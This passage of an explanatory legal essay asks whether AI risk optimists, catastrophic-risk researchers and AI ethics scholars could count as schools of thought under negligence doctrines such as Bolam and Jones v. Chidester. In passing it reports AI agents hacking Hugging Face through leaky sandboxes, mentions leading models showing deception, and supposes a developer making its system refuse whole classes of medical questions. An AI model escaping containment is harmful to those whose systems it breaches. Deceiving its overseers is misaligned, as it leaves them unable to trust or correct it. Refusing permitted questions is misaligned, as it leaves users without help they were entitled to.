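# Do AI risk optimists, catastrophic-risk researchers and AI ethics scholars count as schools of thought in negligence law?

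## What do the schools-of-thought rules protect, and could an AI developer use them?

Negligence is the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Judges in England and the American states have developed most of it case by case, and a claimant (a plaintiff in America) has to prove much the same things in both countries. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to take care, and must have breached it by falling below the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires. The breach must also have caused an injury, in a way that was not too remote or unforeseeable. If a driver runs a red light and hits nothing, the driver may get a ticket, but nobody has a negligence claim (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

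Experts in negligence cases usually testify about breach. A jury can judge for itself whether a driver was going too fast, but it needs help to decide whether a surgeon should have loosened a tourniquet sooner. Each side therefore calls surgeons to explain, and they often disagree. English and American courts deal with such disagreements through the schools-of-thought rules. Under these rules, a professional who followed a method that one respected group of experts accepts is not negligent just because another group rejects it.

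Experts on the dangers of AI disagree at least as sharply as surgeons do. Risk optimists think catastrophic harm from AI is unlikely, or manageable by ordinary means. Catastrophic-risk researchers think advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, and work to prevent it. AI ethics scholars study discrimination, exploitation, opacity and other harms of systems already in use. Suppose an AI system injures someone, the victim sues the company that built it, and the company answers that it took the precautions one of these groups recommends. Whether that is a defence depends on what the schools-of-thought rules protect and whether AI developers can invoke them.

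### Custom is usually only evidence

For most defendants, doing what everyone else in the trade does is good evidence of care, but not conclusive. The standard American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Although hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand found the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a cheap and available device, and that the courts ultimately decide what care requires.

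Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, describes the same idea as a shift from ordinary care (how people usually behave) to reasonable care (how they should behave). On this view, an AI company gains little by showing that its competitors do the same thing if the whole industry takes too little care.

Doctors and lawyers are held to a different standard, which Choi calls "customary care". A court finds them liable only when they depart from an established custom of practice. Where the profession has several schools of thought, following a minority one meets the standard, however strongly the other schools object. Choi attributes this exception to the disagreement within the field. Without a consensus on what is reasonable, judges and juries have no single standard to apply, so they rely on what practitioners actually do.

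### The English rule: Bolam, Maynard and Bolitho

The English version comes from a jury trial in February 1957. John Bolam had received electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in London, and the convulsions fractured his bones. The staff had not given him a muscle relaxant, held him down or warned him that fractures could happen, and he sued over all three. According to *A responsible body of medical men*, by the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, Bolam's side called a distinguished psychiatrist who thought it "foolhardy" to leave out manual restraint and who always warned his own patients. Other psychiatrists thought a warning unnecessary, and one worried that the full details might drive a patient away. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* explains that significant medical opinion also opposed relaxants and restraints, partly because doctors believed that holding a patient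 down could make a fracture more likely.

Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the field. He added that a doctor is not negligent merely because another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital. His direction is now known as the Bolam test, and a group of experts whose acceptance satisfies it is called a responsible body.

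McNair did not ask how many psychiatrists were on each side. His direction also referred to anyone who exercises "some special skill or competence", which is wider than medicine and arguably wider than the professions. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, an entry in a reference service for surveyors, describes the direction as the test for professional negligence in all fields. Judges have since worked with this line of cases in claims against solicitors, vets and an auction house.

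A judge cannot find a professional negligent merely because the judge prefers one body of professional opinion to another. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held this in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, reported in 1984. Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but feared Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and they carried out an exploratory operation before the tuberculosis test came back. The operation damaged a nerve that controls the voice. The trial judge preferred the patient's expert, who thought they should have waited. Lord Scarman held that this preference was no basis for finding negligence, since differences of opinion exist in every profession.

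The worry is that a profession can now excuse almost anything that a few of its members do. Keown (1995), in *The Rise and Rise of "the Bolam test"*, argued that English judges had deferred too much to doctors and should firmly take back control over what a doctor owes a patient. Two years later, the House of Lords regained a little of that control in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*.

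The facts show how strongly the rule can protect a defendant. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment on the case, gives them in detail. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Twice in one afternoon he turned white and struggled for breath. The nursing staff called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, both times, but she did not come. After a third episode his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have attended or sent someone. Intubation (putting a tube down his airway) would have saved him, but Dr Horn said she would not have done it even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether it would have been negligent to attend and not intubate.

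Five experts for Patrick said that any competent doctor would have intubated, certainly after the second episode. Three for the health authority said the symptoms did not call for it. The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that intubation was the safe and logical course, but thought that accepting it would mean substituting his own views for those of medical experts. He found for the authority, and the House of Lords upheld his decision.

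But Lord Browne-Wilkinson also made clear that a court does not have to accept a body of opinion just because distinguished people hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis. When the question involves weighing risks against benefits, as it usually does, the judge must be satisfied that the experts considered that comparison and reached a defensible conclusion. This test is called the Bolitho check, and in principle an expert fails it if their only evidence is that everybody does it this way.

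In practice, this test excludes very few expert opinions. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that it would "very seldom be right" to call a competent expert's genuine view unreasonable, and that a judge may set a body of opinion aside only if it "cannot be logically supported at all". The opinion in Bolitho passed easily. Intubation would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which carried its own risks, so a doctor could rationally decide against it.

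He pointed to two earlier cases where a court had set expert opinion aside. In one, Hong Kong solicitors had followed local practice by handing over mortgage money in return for a promise from the other side's solicitor. In the other, *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's septic spots contained organisms that could lead to blood poisoning but did not give penicillin. The doctor lost even though several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. Lord Justice Sachs said that where a profession leaves a gap "by which risks of grave danger are knowingly taken", the court must examine it anxiously, however small the risk, and particularly if the risk could be avoided easily and cheaply. Anyone who thinks AI companies are taking a small risk of catastrophe will want to quote that passage, but it assumes everyone knows the risk exists. A dispute about whether the risk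 exists is different and harder to resolve.

The Bolam test still applies to diagnosis and treatment. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously used it, as qualified by Bolitho, to decide which alternative treatments count as reasonable (Crown Office Chambers, *McCulloch*, 2023). The test no longer governs the advice a doctor must give, a change that *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) traces to *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. One of John Bolam's three complaints, the lack of a warning, would therefore fall outside the test today.

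### The American rule: Jones v. Chidester

The American counterpart is the two-schools doctrine, and its fullest statement comes from Pennsylvania. In November 1979 Dr John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg. He used a tourniquet to keep blood out of the way, tightening and releasing it at intervals. After the operation, Jones had a nerve injury and drop foot. At the trial in 1988, both sides had medical experts who supported their case. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not liable merely for choosing a treatment that a "reputable and respected" body of experts supports, even if another body favours a different one. The jury found for the doctor.

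Jones appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jury to consider how many doctors supported the treatment, as well as whether they were respected. The state's Supreme Court agreed and ordered a new trial. Writing for the court in *Jones v. Chidester*, Papadakos (1992) reviewed seventy years of Pennsylvania cases and found that judges had switched between these two tests, often within a single opinion. He combined them, so that where competent medical authority is divided, a doctor escapes liability if the treatment had the support of "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals in his given area of expertise". Requiring respected supporters is meant to secure quality, and requiring a considerable number of them is meant to secure something like general acceptance, though they need not be a majority and the court refused to set a figure.

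This is a complete defence, and the defendant has to prove it. Papadakos did not think this would be hard. If an expert for the doctor testifies that a considerable number of professionals agree with the treatment, and gives factual reasons for saying so, that is enough for the judge to instruct the jury on the doctrine. The jury then decides whether two legitimate schools exist. Justice Zappala joined the opinion but objected "vehemently" to this last step, arguing that the existence of two schools is a question of law for the judge alone. An AI developer would care a great deal about who decides whether its experts amount to a school.

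In England, by contrast, a judge normally hears the whole case without a jury, and the claimant must show that accepted practice was unreasonable. *The Bolam Test Lives On* quotes the textbook writers Kennedy and Grubb, who thought this burden "perhaps impossibly" heavy.

Papadakos listed several other American states, among them Arizona, Florida and Washington, whose courts require only a "respectable minority". An earlier Pennsylvania case, *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), shows how far that can be from Pennsylvania's test. The patient's expert had conceded that a "small respected body" of practitioners would have done what the defendants did, while the great majority would not. That is roughly a respectable minority, but the court thought it fell far short of a considerable number.

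Texas rejected tests that count a treatment's supporters. In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), a case about an unusual operation for emphysema, its Supreme Court thought both formulas might lead jurors to believe they should poll the profession. It asked instead whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have undertaken the treatment in the same circumstances. That sounds much like the ordinary test of reasonable care, applied to a doctor. A defendant can still bring evidence that respected colleagues use the method, but their number doesn't settle whether the defendant was negligent.

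Take a method that eight surgeons in a hundred use, all of them well regarded. In Florida the eight are probably enough. A Pennsylvania defendant would be in trouble, and a Texan one would have to persuade the jury that the method itself was sensible. A small but eminent camp of AI experts could pass or fail in the same way, depending on where the victim sued. (Proving how big the camp is would be a separate headache.)

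### Only defendants can use these rules

All of these rules protect only defendants. A claimant cannot win by showing that a large and distinguished school condemns what the defendant did. McNair's second formula expressly rules that out, and Patrick Bolitho's family lost even though they had five experts and the defendant had three.

This may disappoint people who hope that the law will recognise their side of the AI debate. Even if a court fully accepted catastrophic-risk researchers as a school of thought, that would not help an injured person suing a company that had followed the risk optimists, so long as the optimists were also a responsible body. It would help a company that had hurt someone by following the catastrophic-risk researchers' advice. For example, a developer might make its system refuse a whole class of medical and chemical questions out of caution, and a user might come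 to harm because they didn't get an answer.

Claimants can still challenge the defence by arguing that the group supporting the defendant is too small or too poorly regarded to count, or that its opinion fails the Bolitho check. They can also argue that the defendant used an accepted method but carried it out badly. Justice McDermott, who wrote separately in *Jones v. Chidester*, took the doctrine to be about whether a doctor should have used a treatment at all, assuming the doctor then carried it out properly. Support for a respected method of testing models would not protect a developer who ran the test badly.

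### Are AI developers professionals?

Nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can strike a developer off. Choi therefore begins by applying the ordinary negligence standard to AI developers. Every modeller, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. Modellers would not, however, have to use cutting-edge research that has not yet become established practice. This limit helps developers, but it is a problem for any camp that mainly produces new research.

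Choi doubts whether a single standard of reasonableness can exist for this kind of work. Conventional software has never had one, despite long efforts to define reasonable development. The factions remain sharply divided, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. Choi leaves open whether AI developers will agree on methods or split into what he calls "guilded sects".

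He sees some reason to expect common ground. Commercial AI systems all rely on machine learning from data, the most capable ones use deep neural networks with a narrow range of designs, and the community that builds them is small and hard to get into. But the early attempts at standards were vague. He cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad values such as safety, fairness and explainability and leaves the thresholds to human judgement. The framework also refers to a "current lack of consensus" on how to measure those values.

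Choi therefore thinks customary care is arguably the better fit for AI, because it would leave room for different approaches while the field is still changing. He insists that this would not let the industry regulate itself. Experts would have to testify under oath about what the custom is, which would bring practices into the open, and courts could still impose liability for conduct so plainly bad that no expert is needed to recognize it. Developers would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when he wrote in 2024. Unlike many commentators, Choi does not think a profession must have a licensing system, though he sees its use for screening out people without credentials.

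His argument is about what courts should do, and it can be challenged. A doctor exercises judgement on behalf of a particular patient, who at least knows about the relationship. An AI developer mostly works for an employer, and the people a system injures may be strangers to both. It is not obvious why those strangers should bear the consequences of the developer's choice of school.

The facts he relies on are also in tension with his argument. If a handful of companies build the most capable systems in much the same way, then "custom" means only those companies' habits, which is the situation *The T.J. Hooper* was meant to deal with. The special rule for professionals was justified by disagreement among experts, so the case for applying it to AI developers weakens as these companies converge on method, and fails if no real disputes about method remain.

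Choi describes customary care as resting on what people in a field actually do, not on claims about what they ought to do. On that description, a group of academics who recommend a safeguard that no developer uses would count for little. The courts' wording is broader. McNair referred to a practice that a responsible body accepts as proper, and the Pennsylvania judges to a treatment that a considerable number advocate, so a person could presumably belong to either group by endorsing a method they had never used. But the judges had practising doctors in mind, and no court has yet had to decide how these rules apply to a field in which many of the most vocal experts don't build the technology.

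### The UK legal statement of July 2026

English lawyers now have something closer to an official view, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026 (Henderson Chambers, *Lucy McCormick Co-Authors UKJT Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge of England and Wales, leads the taskforce, which clarifies how existing law applies to new technology and has the backing of the Ministry of Justice. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*), and Mishcon de Reya expects this one to be persuasive too (*AI and liability*, 2026).

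The taskforce sees no conceptual difficulty in applying negligence to AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises its view that most defendants are judged against what a reasonable person in their position should have done. A professional is judged against how a reasonable body of the profession would have acted, which is essentially the Bolam test.

Developers seem to fall on the first side of that line. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* covers the January 2026 draft, in which the taskforce discussed developers under the general law of negligence and asked what a "reasonable programmer" could have predicted. The taskforce used the "reasonable body" wording for people who use AI in serving clients, such as solicitors. The final statement keeps the reasonable programmer, according to Mandagere (2026) in *You could be liable for not using AI*. A claim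 may fail if such a programmer would have found it hard to foresee how the system failed. Where a system learned its behaviour from data and its developers cannot explain why it acted as it did, the taskforce suggests that courts look at the data they trained it on and how they tested its outputs.

Developers may still be able to rely on Bolam. McNair started from special skill, which a reasonable programmer has. A developer's barrister could fairly argue that a court should decide what a reasonable programmer does by asking whether a responsible body of programmers would have done the same. But the taskforce has not put developers among the professions, and a court that follows the statement would more naturally start from the general test.

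Professionals who decide whether to use an AI system can clearly rely on Bolam. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the taskforce's example of a radiologist who declines to use an AI system that is good at finding tumours. The radiologist may be open to criticism, especially if the refusal does not withstand logical analysis, and Clyde & Co expect the argument to depend on whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports the refusal. That body would consist of radiologists, and the camps in the AI risk debate would have no particular standing in it.

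The standard of care may never come up for the makers of the largest general-purpose models, because the claimant has to establish a duty first. The taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses it could not foresee. The maker of a narrow tool, such as one that reads scans for radiologists, may well owe one if it should have known about errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The taskforce says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by building a model without suitable safeguards, but such cases are likely to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some knives will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, since the misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife. Pinsent Masons read the taskforce as saying that the more a system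 can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does.

### The same disagreement without the special rules

If a court decides that developers are ordinary defendants, it can still hear from experts. The taskforce expects expert evidence and industry guidance to be a "useful yardstick" of reasonable care, in the words Mandagere quotes. A risk optimist can testify that the company's precautions were sensible, and a catastrophic-risk researcher or an AI ethics scholar can dispute that.

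The schools-of-thought rules limit how far a judge or jury may resolve a disagreement between experts. *The Bolam Test Lives On* criticizes Bolam and Maynard for preventing judges from deciding between competing witnesses, which is one of a trial judge's main tasks in any other kind of case. Under the ordinary standard, the trial in Bolitho could have gone the other way. The judge found the argument for intubation attractive, and five experts supported it. He could have accepted their evidence over that of the other three and found that a reasonable doctor would have intubated.

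An AI company would be in the same position. Support from one camp would count in its favour but would not decide the case. On Choi's account, following a published standard would be persuasive but not automatic proof of care. The claimant could also cite the other camps as evidence that someone had foreseen the danger and that a workable precaution existed. Under Bolam, that evidence fails if any responsible body of opinion supports the defendant.

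People who want AI developers to carry the responsibilities of a profession should probably first consider that professional status would bring legal protection as well as duties and perhaps licences. Developers who could find respectable colleagues to agree with them would be judged by the most forgiving standard of care in negligence law.

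## Who are the three camps, and how distinct are they?

A developer looking for respectable colleagues could turn to the risk optimists, the catastrophic-risk researchers or the AI ethics scholars. None of these groups has a formal membership. Most people in them did not choose their label, and some reject it. The best guide to who belongs where is their own recent work, in which people under the same label make some very different claims.

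### Risk optimists

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known expert who dismisses the idea that people could lose control of AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, and now runs the company AMI Labs. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed the humans, saying that the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them and that the sandboxes that should have isolated them were "leaky and horribly designed".

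LeCun gave fuller reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which Park (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24. He argued that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. With proper safety standards, in his view, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. The claim about today's systems could go out of date quickly. The comparison with jets should last longer, but it depends on somebody setting the standards and following them. LeCun thinks ordinary engineering is enough, but his position still requires developers to do that engineering.

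Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, agrees with much of this but is hard to call an optimist. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a science-fiction term, and he blamed the Hugging Face hack mainly on "bad engineering practices". But he also thinks the leading AI companies could collapse, and he describes their appeals for regulation as theatre.

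Other optimists want companies to build faster. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. Another argument for speed is rivalry with China. Neither argument depends on LeCun's view of a takeover, since someone could believe the danger is real and still accept it for the sake of cures or national power. Some chief executives seem to hold roughly that view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted that AI could bring a century of progress in a few years, and LeCun complains that Amodei also tells the public AI could kill everyone.

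Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed optimistic position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial.

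Narayanan and Kapoor start from how technologies spread. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the big economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve very quickly. AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene.

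Narayanan and Kapoor think about loss of control in the same way. The fear is that more capable AI systems will gain more power, and that humans will then lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they would not let AI systems acquire dangerous amounts of power. The researchers they criticise doubt that anyone can stop the systems from acquiring it, and concentrate on giving them safe goals.

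Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could help to find out. Similarly, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, it was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. In a famous thought experiment, an AI consumes the world's resources because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot that stole paperclips from a shop would fail at simple jobs, and its owners would redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

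That works better for a clumsy system than for a deceptive one, which might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They think that if AI is a normal technology, bias, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than these risks.

Their position has since moved a little. They had said little about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they thought the main bottlenecks lay outside the systems, where better technical design would not remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if developers achieved such a loop. In the conference keynote *What will be left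 for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had made measuring progress towards AI self-improvement the first item on the research agenda of their new non-profit, STABL (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected papers written by leading AI agents, and the three researchers conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Unlike LeCun, they have named a development that would count heavily against their view.

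### Catastrophic-risk researchers

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, expects that development. Its team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that the arguments about what AI cannot do will stop mattering. The reply accepts that progress will be continuous, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous and is too steep to ski down safely. This is also a fair reply to LeCun's point about gradual progress, which rules out a sudden jump but not very fast progress.

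The two teams disagree about the present as well as the future. To show how fast AI is spreading, the *AI 2027* team cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is at the more hopeful end of the camp. He is deeply worried about advanced AI but thinks researchers can design something safer. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In the interview with Cerf, Jordan found no step of Geoffrey Hinton's argument for superintelligence credible, but said Bengio was a little different because he does practical work on safety.

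Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are at the other end. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence developed with anything like present methods would kill everybody, and they want governments to stop anyone from making one.

The difference would matter to a developer in court. Bengio might be able to describe how a careful company builds an advanced system. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a careful company does not try to build superintelligence at all, so a company that was trying to build it could hardly claim that Yudkowsky and Soares accepted its methods.

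Catastrophic-risk researchers also study disasters other than runaway AI, such as terrorists using AI to create pathogens, armies and companies handing decisions to AI as they race each other, and accidents in badly run organisations. A researcher who works on pathogens need not have a view on whether AI systems will seek power.

### AI ethics scholars

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that there is any such thing as AI to be optimistic or pessimistic about. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. By this account, John McCarthy coined it to attract funding for a summer project in 1956, and people now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces, produce text or purport to spot criminals from photographs. If Bender is right, a court should be suspicious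 of anyone who offers to testify as an expert on AI in general.

Bender also rejects the compromise many institutions have settled on, which is to recognise the harms of these systems while leaving room for responsible use. Bender and Muldowney (2026) call this an "untenable middle ground" in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*. They object to the systems themselves, the companies behind them and the governments that increasingly serve those companies, and say their objection has nothing to do with users' personal ethics.

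Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, aims much of her criticism at the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites her work with Émile Torres among research that contests the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI. It also draws on Deborah Raji, who questions whether AI is as general as its makers suggest and criticises the pursuit of record benchmark scores.

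Raji is best known for auditing, which means testing systems for failures that their makers missed or did not look for. An auditor can tell a developer what to check before release and what to fix, and a court in a negligence case could compare those precautions with what the developer did. Bender and Muldowney propose no such precautions because they do not think better checks would make these products acceptable. Both approaches come under "AI ethics", much as Bengio and Yudkowsky both come under "catastrophic risk".

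Like LeCun, many of these scholars don't believe in superintelligence, but they don't share his optimism. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) accuses "doomers" of vastly exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring society's ability to respond. But Watters is just as hostile to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that calling AI normal makes its spread look like inevitable progress, when it results from decisions by powerful people that others could refuse to accept.

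### Do the camps exist as clusters of belief?

The labels could still describe real groups if the same beliefs tended to go together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for such patterns. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and reported how well they knew various technical terms.

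Field describes two clusters of people. Those in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This split looks a lot like the dispute between LeCun and the *AI 2027* team.

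"Cluster" is a slightly strong word for what Field found, though. Field linked two beliefs whenever people's answers correlated at 0.25 or above. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, although some of the links were stronger. Field also did not sort the respondents into groups, so the survey doesn't show how many people were somewhere in the middle.

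About 77 per cent of respondents (78 in Field's abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures add up to 120, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think that people exaggerate a risk and still want colleagues to guard against it. But the overlap makes it hard to count how many people belong to each camp.

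Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Another 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract wrongly reports as the share who had heard of it. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts.

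People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, against 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who find the arguments weak may also stop reading about them. Field also gave each respondent a short text at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and the warnings did not clearly change anyone's mind. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only lack information. The gap in knowledge would still be useful in cross-examination, because a court applying the Bolitho check looks at whether the experts considered the risks before reaching their view.

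With 111 respondents, chance alone would put the true value of the 77 per cent figure anywhere from about 69 to 85 per cent. The low response rate is a bigger problem. Nine in ten people never replied, and those with strong views on AI safety may have been either more likely or less likely to answer. The subgroups are also tiny. The averages Field reports for AI safety researchers all match multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to come from seven people. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

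Support for building faster rests on equally few answers. Field writes that "36" of the industry professionals preferred rapid development, presumably meaning 36 per cent. The averages for that group are consistent with 14 people, so this would be five of them. The survey is decent evidence that certain beliefs go together among machine-learning researchers who are willing to answer questions about them, but a court could not use it to determine how large either group is.

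Field's survey also could not have identified the AI ethics scholars as a separate group, because none of its nine statements concerns discrimination, labour or surveillance. One respondent wrote in that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which fits neither cluster. If Field had asked Bender only about off switches and self-preservation, her answers might well have placed her with LeCun in the cluster that sees AI as a controllable tool.

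### Why a court would have to look behind the label

Narayanan and Kapoor best illustrate the difficulty. They became known for criticizing AI already in use. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about products that do not and cannot work as advertised. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among researchers, cites their work on faulty testing alongside Raji's on badly constructed data sets. On that record, they belong with the AI ethics scholars.

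Since 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has become the standard reply to predictions of catastrophe. Prospect magazine set it against "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In a rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan is an optimist in any ordinary sense of the word. In slides for a World Bank conference, which share the essay's title, he writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

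Watters wonders what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", since the products still do not work as advertised. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their subject changed, from the present and near-term effects of AI to its medium-term effects. They also deny being AI sceptics. They are both optimists and ethics scholars, which is possible because "optimist" describes how likely they think a catastrophe is and "ethics scholar" describes which harms they study.

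Other accounts of the debate group people differently. *The missing quadrant* sorts them by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that. It groups AI chief executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share that expectation but want to slow the technology down. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor counted just two camps, an established AI safety coalition and the sceptics of catastrophe who had come together in 2024, especially in the fight over a Californian AI safety bill. People can oppose the same bill without agreeing on how a developer should test a model.

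A court applying the Bolam test would need that shared idea, because it must decide whether a responsible body accepts the practice that the defendant followed. Suppose that someone who lost data in the Hugging Face hack sued OpenAI, and OpenAI looked for a risk optimist to defend its precautions. LeCun has called the incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes horribly designed, and Jordan has called the experiments stupid. Both blame the engineers because they are confident that AI will not take over the world, so their testimony would help the victim rather than OpenAI.

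Narayanan and Kapoor could likewise testify for either side, depending on the harm. They would be natural witnesses for a job applicant rejected by a useless hiring tool. They might also help a developer accused of doing too little about misalignment, because they think the main defences against it belong outside the model.

Experts also have interests. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, warned lawmakers to look for the motives behind the rival factions' arguments, such as business revenue for some and national security for others. LeCun runs an AI company that competes with the companies he attacks. A judge would want to know this, though it doesn't make him wrong about sandboxes.

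A judge also couldn't learn much from the number of people who accept a camp's general outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as "a very weak claim", and say that anyone who shares their account of how technology affects society already accepts it. By that standard, their school may be very large. But a Pennsylvania court would want a considerable number of respected professionals who support the particular precaution, and a person can believe that AI spreads slowly without having an opinion on OpenAI's sandboxes.

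## Do the camps disagree about safety methods?

The schools-of-thought rules protect a practice, so an AI expert in court would have to say whether a careful company tests its models for a given danger, lets outsiders inspect them, or stops training when something goes wrong. If two camps answer such a question differently, they disagree about which precaution is proper. This is a method dispute, the kind of disagreement the judges had in mind.

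Risk optimists and catastrophic-risk researchers have fewer disputes about safety methods than their public quarrels suggest, at least for current systems, though they do disagree about pausing. Some of the disputes most like the one between the psychiatrists in Bolam's case are among catastrophic-risk researchers themselves.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on

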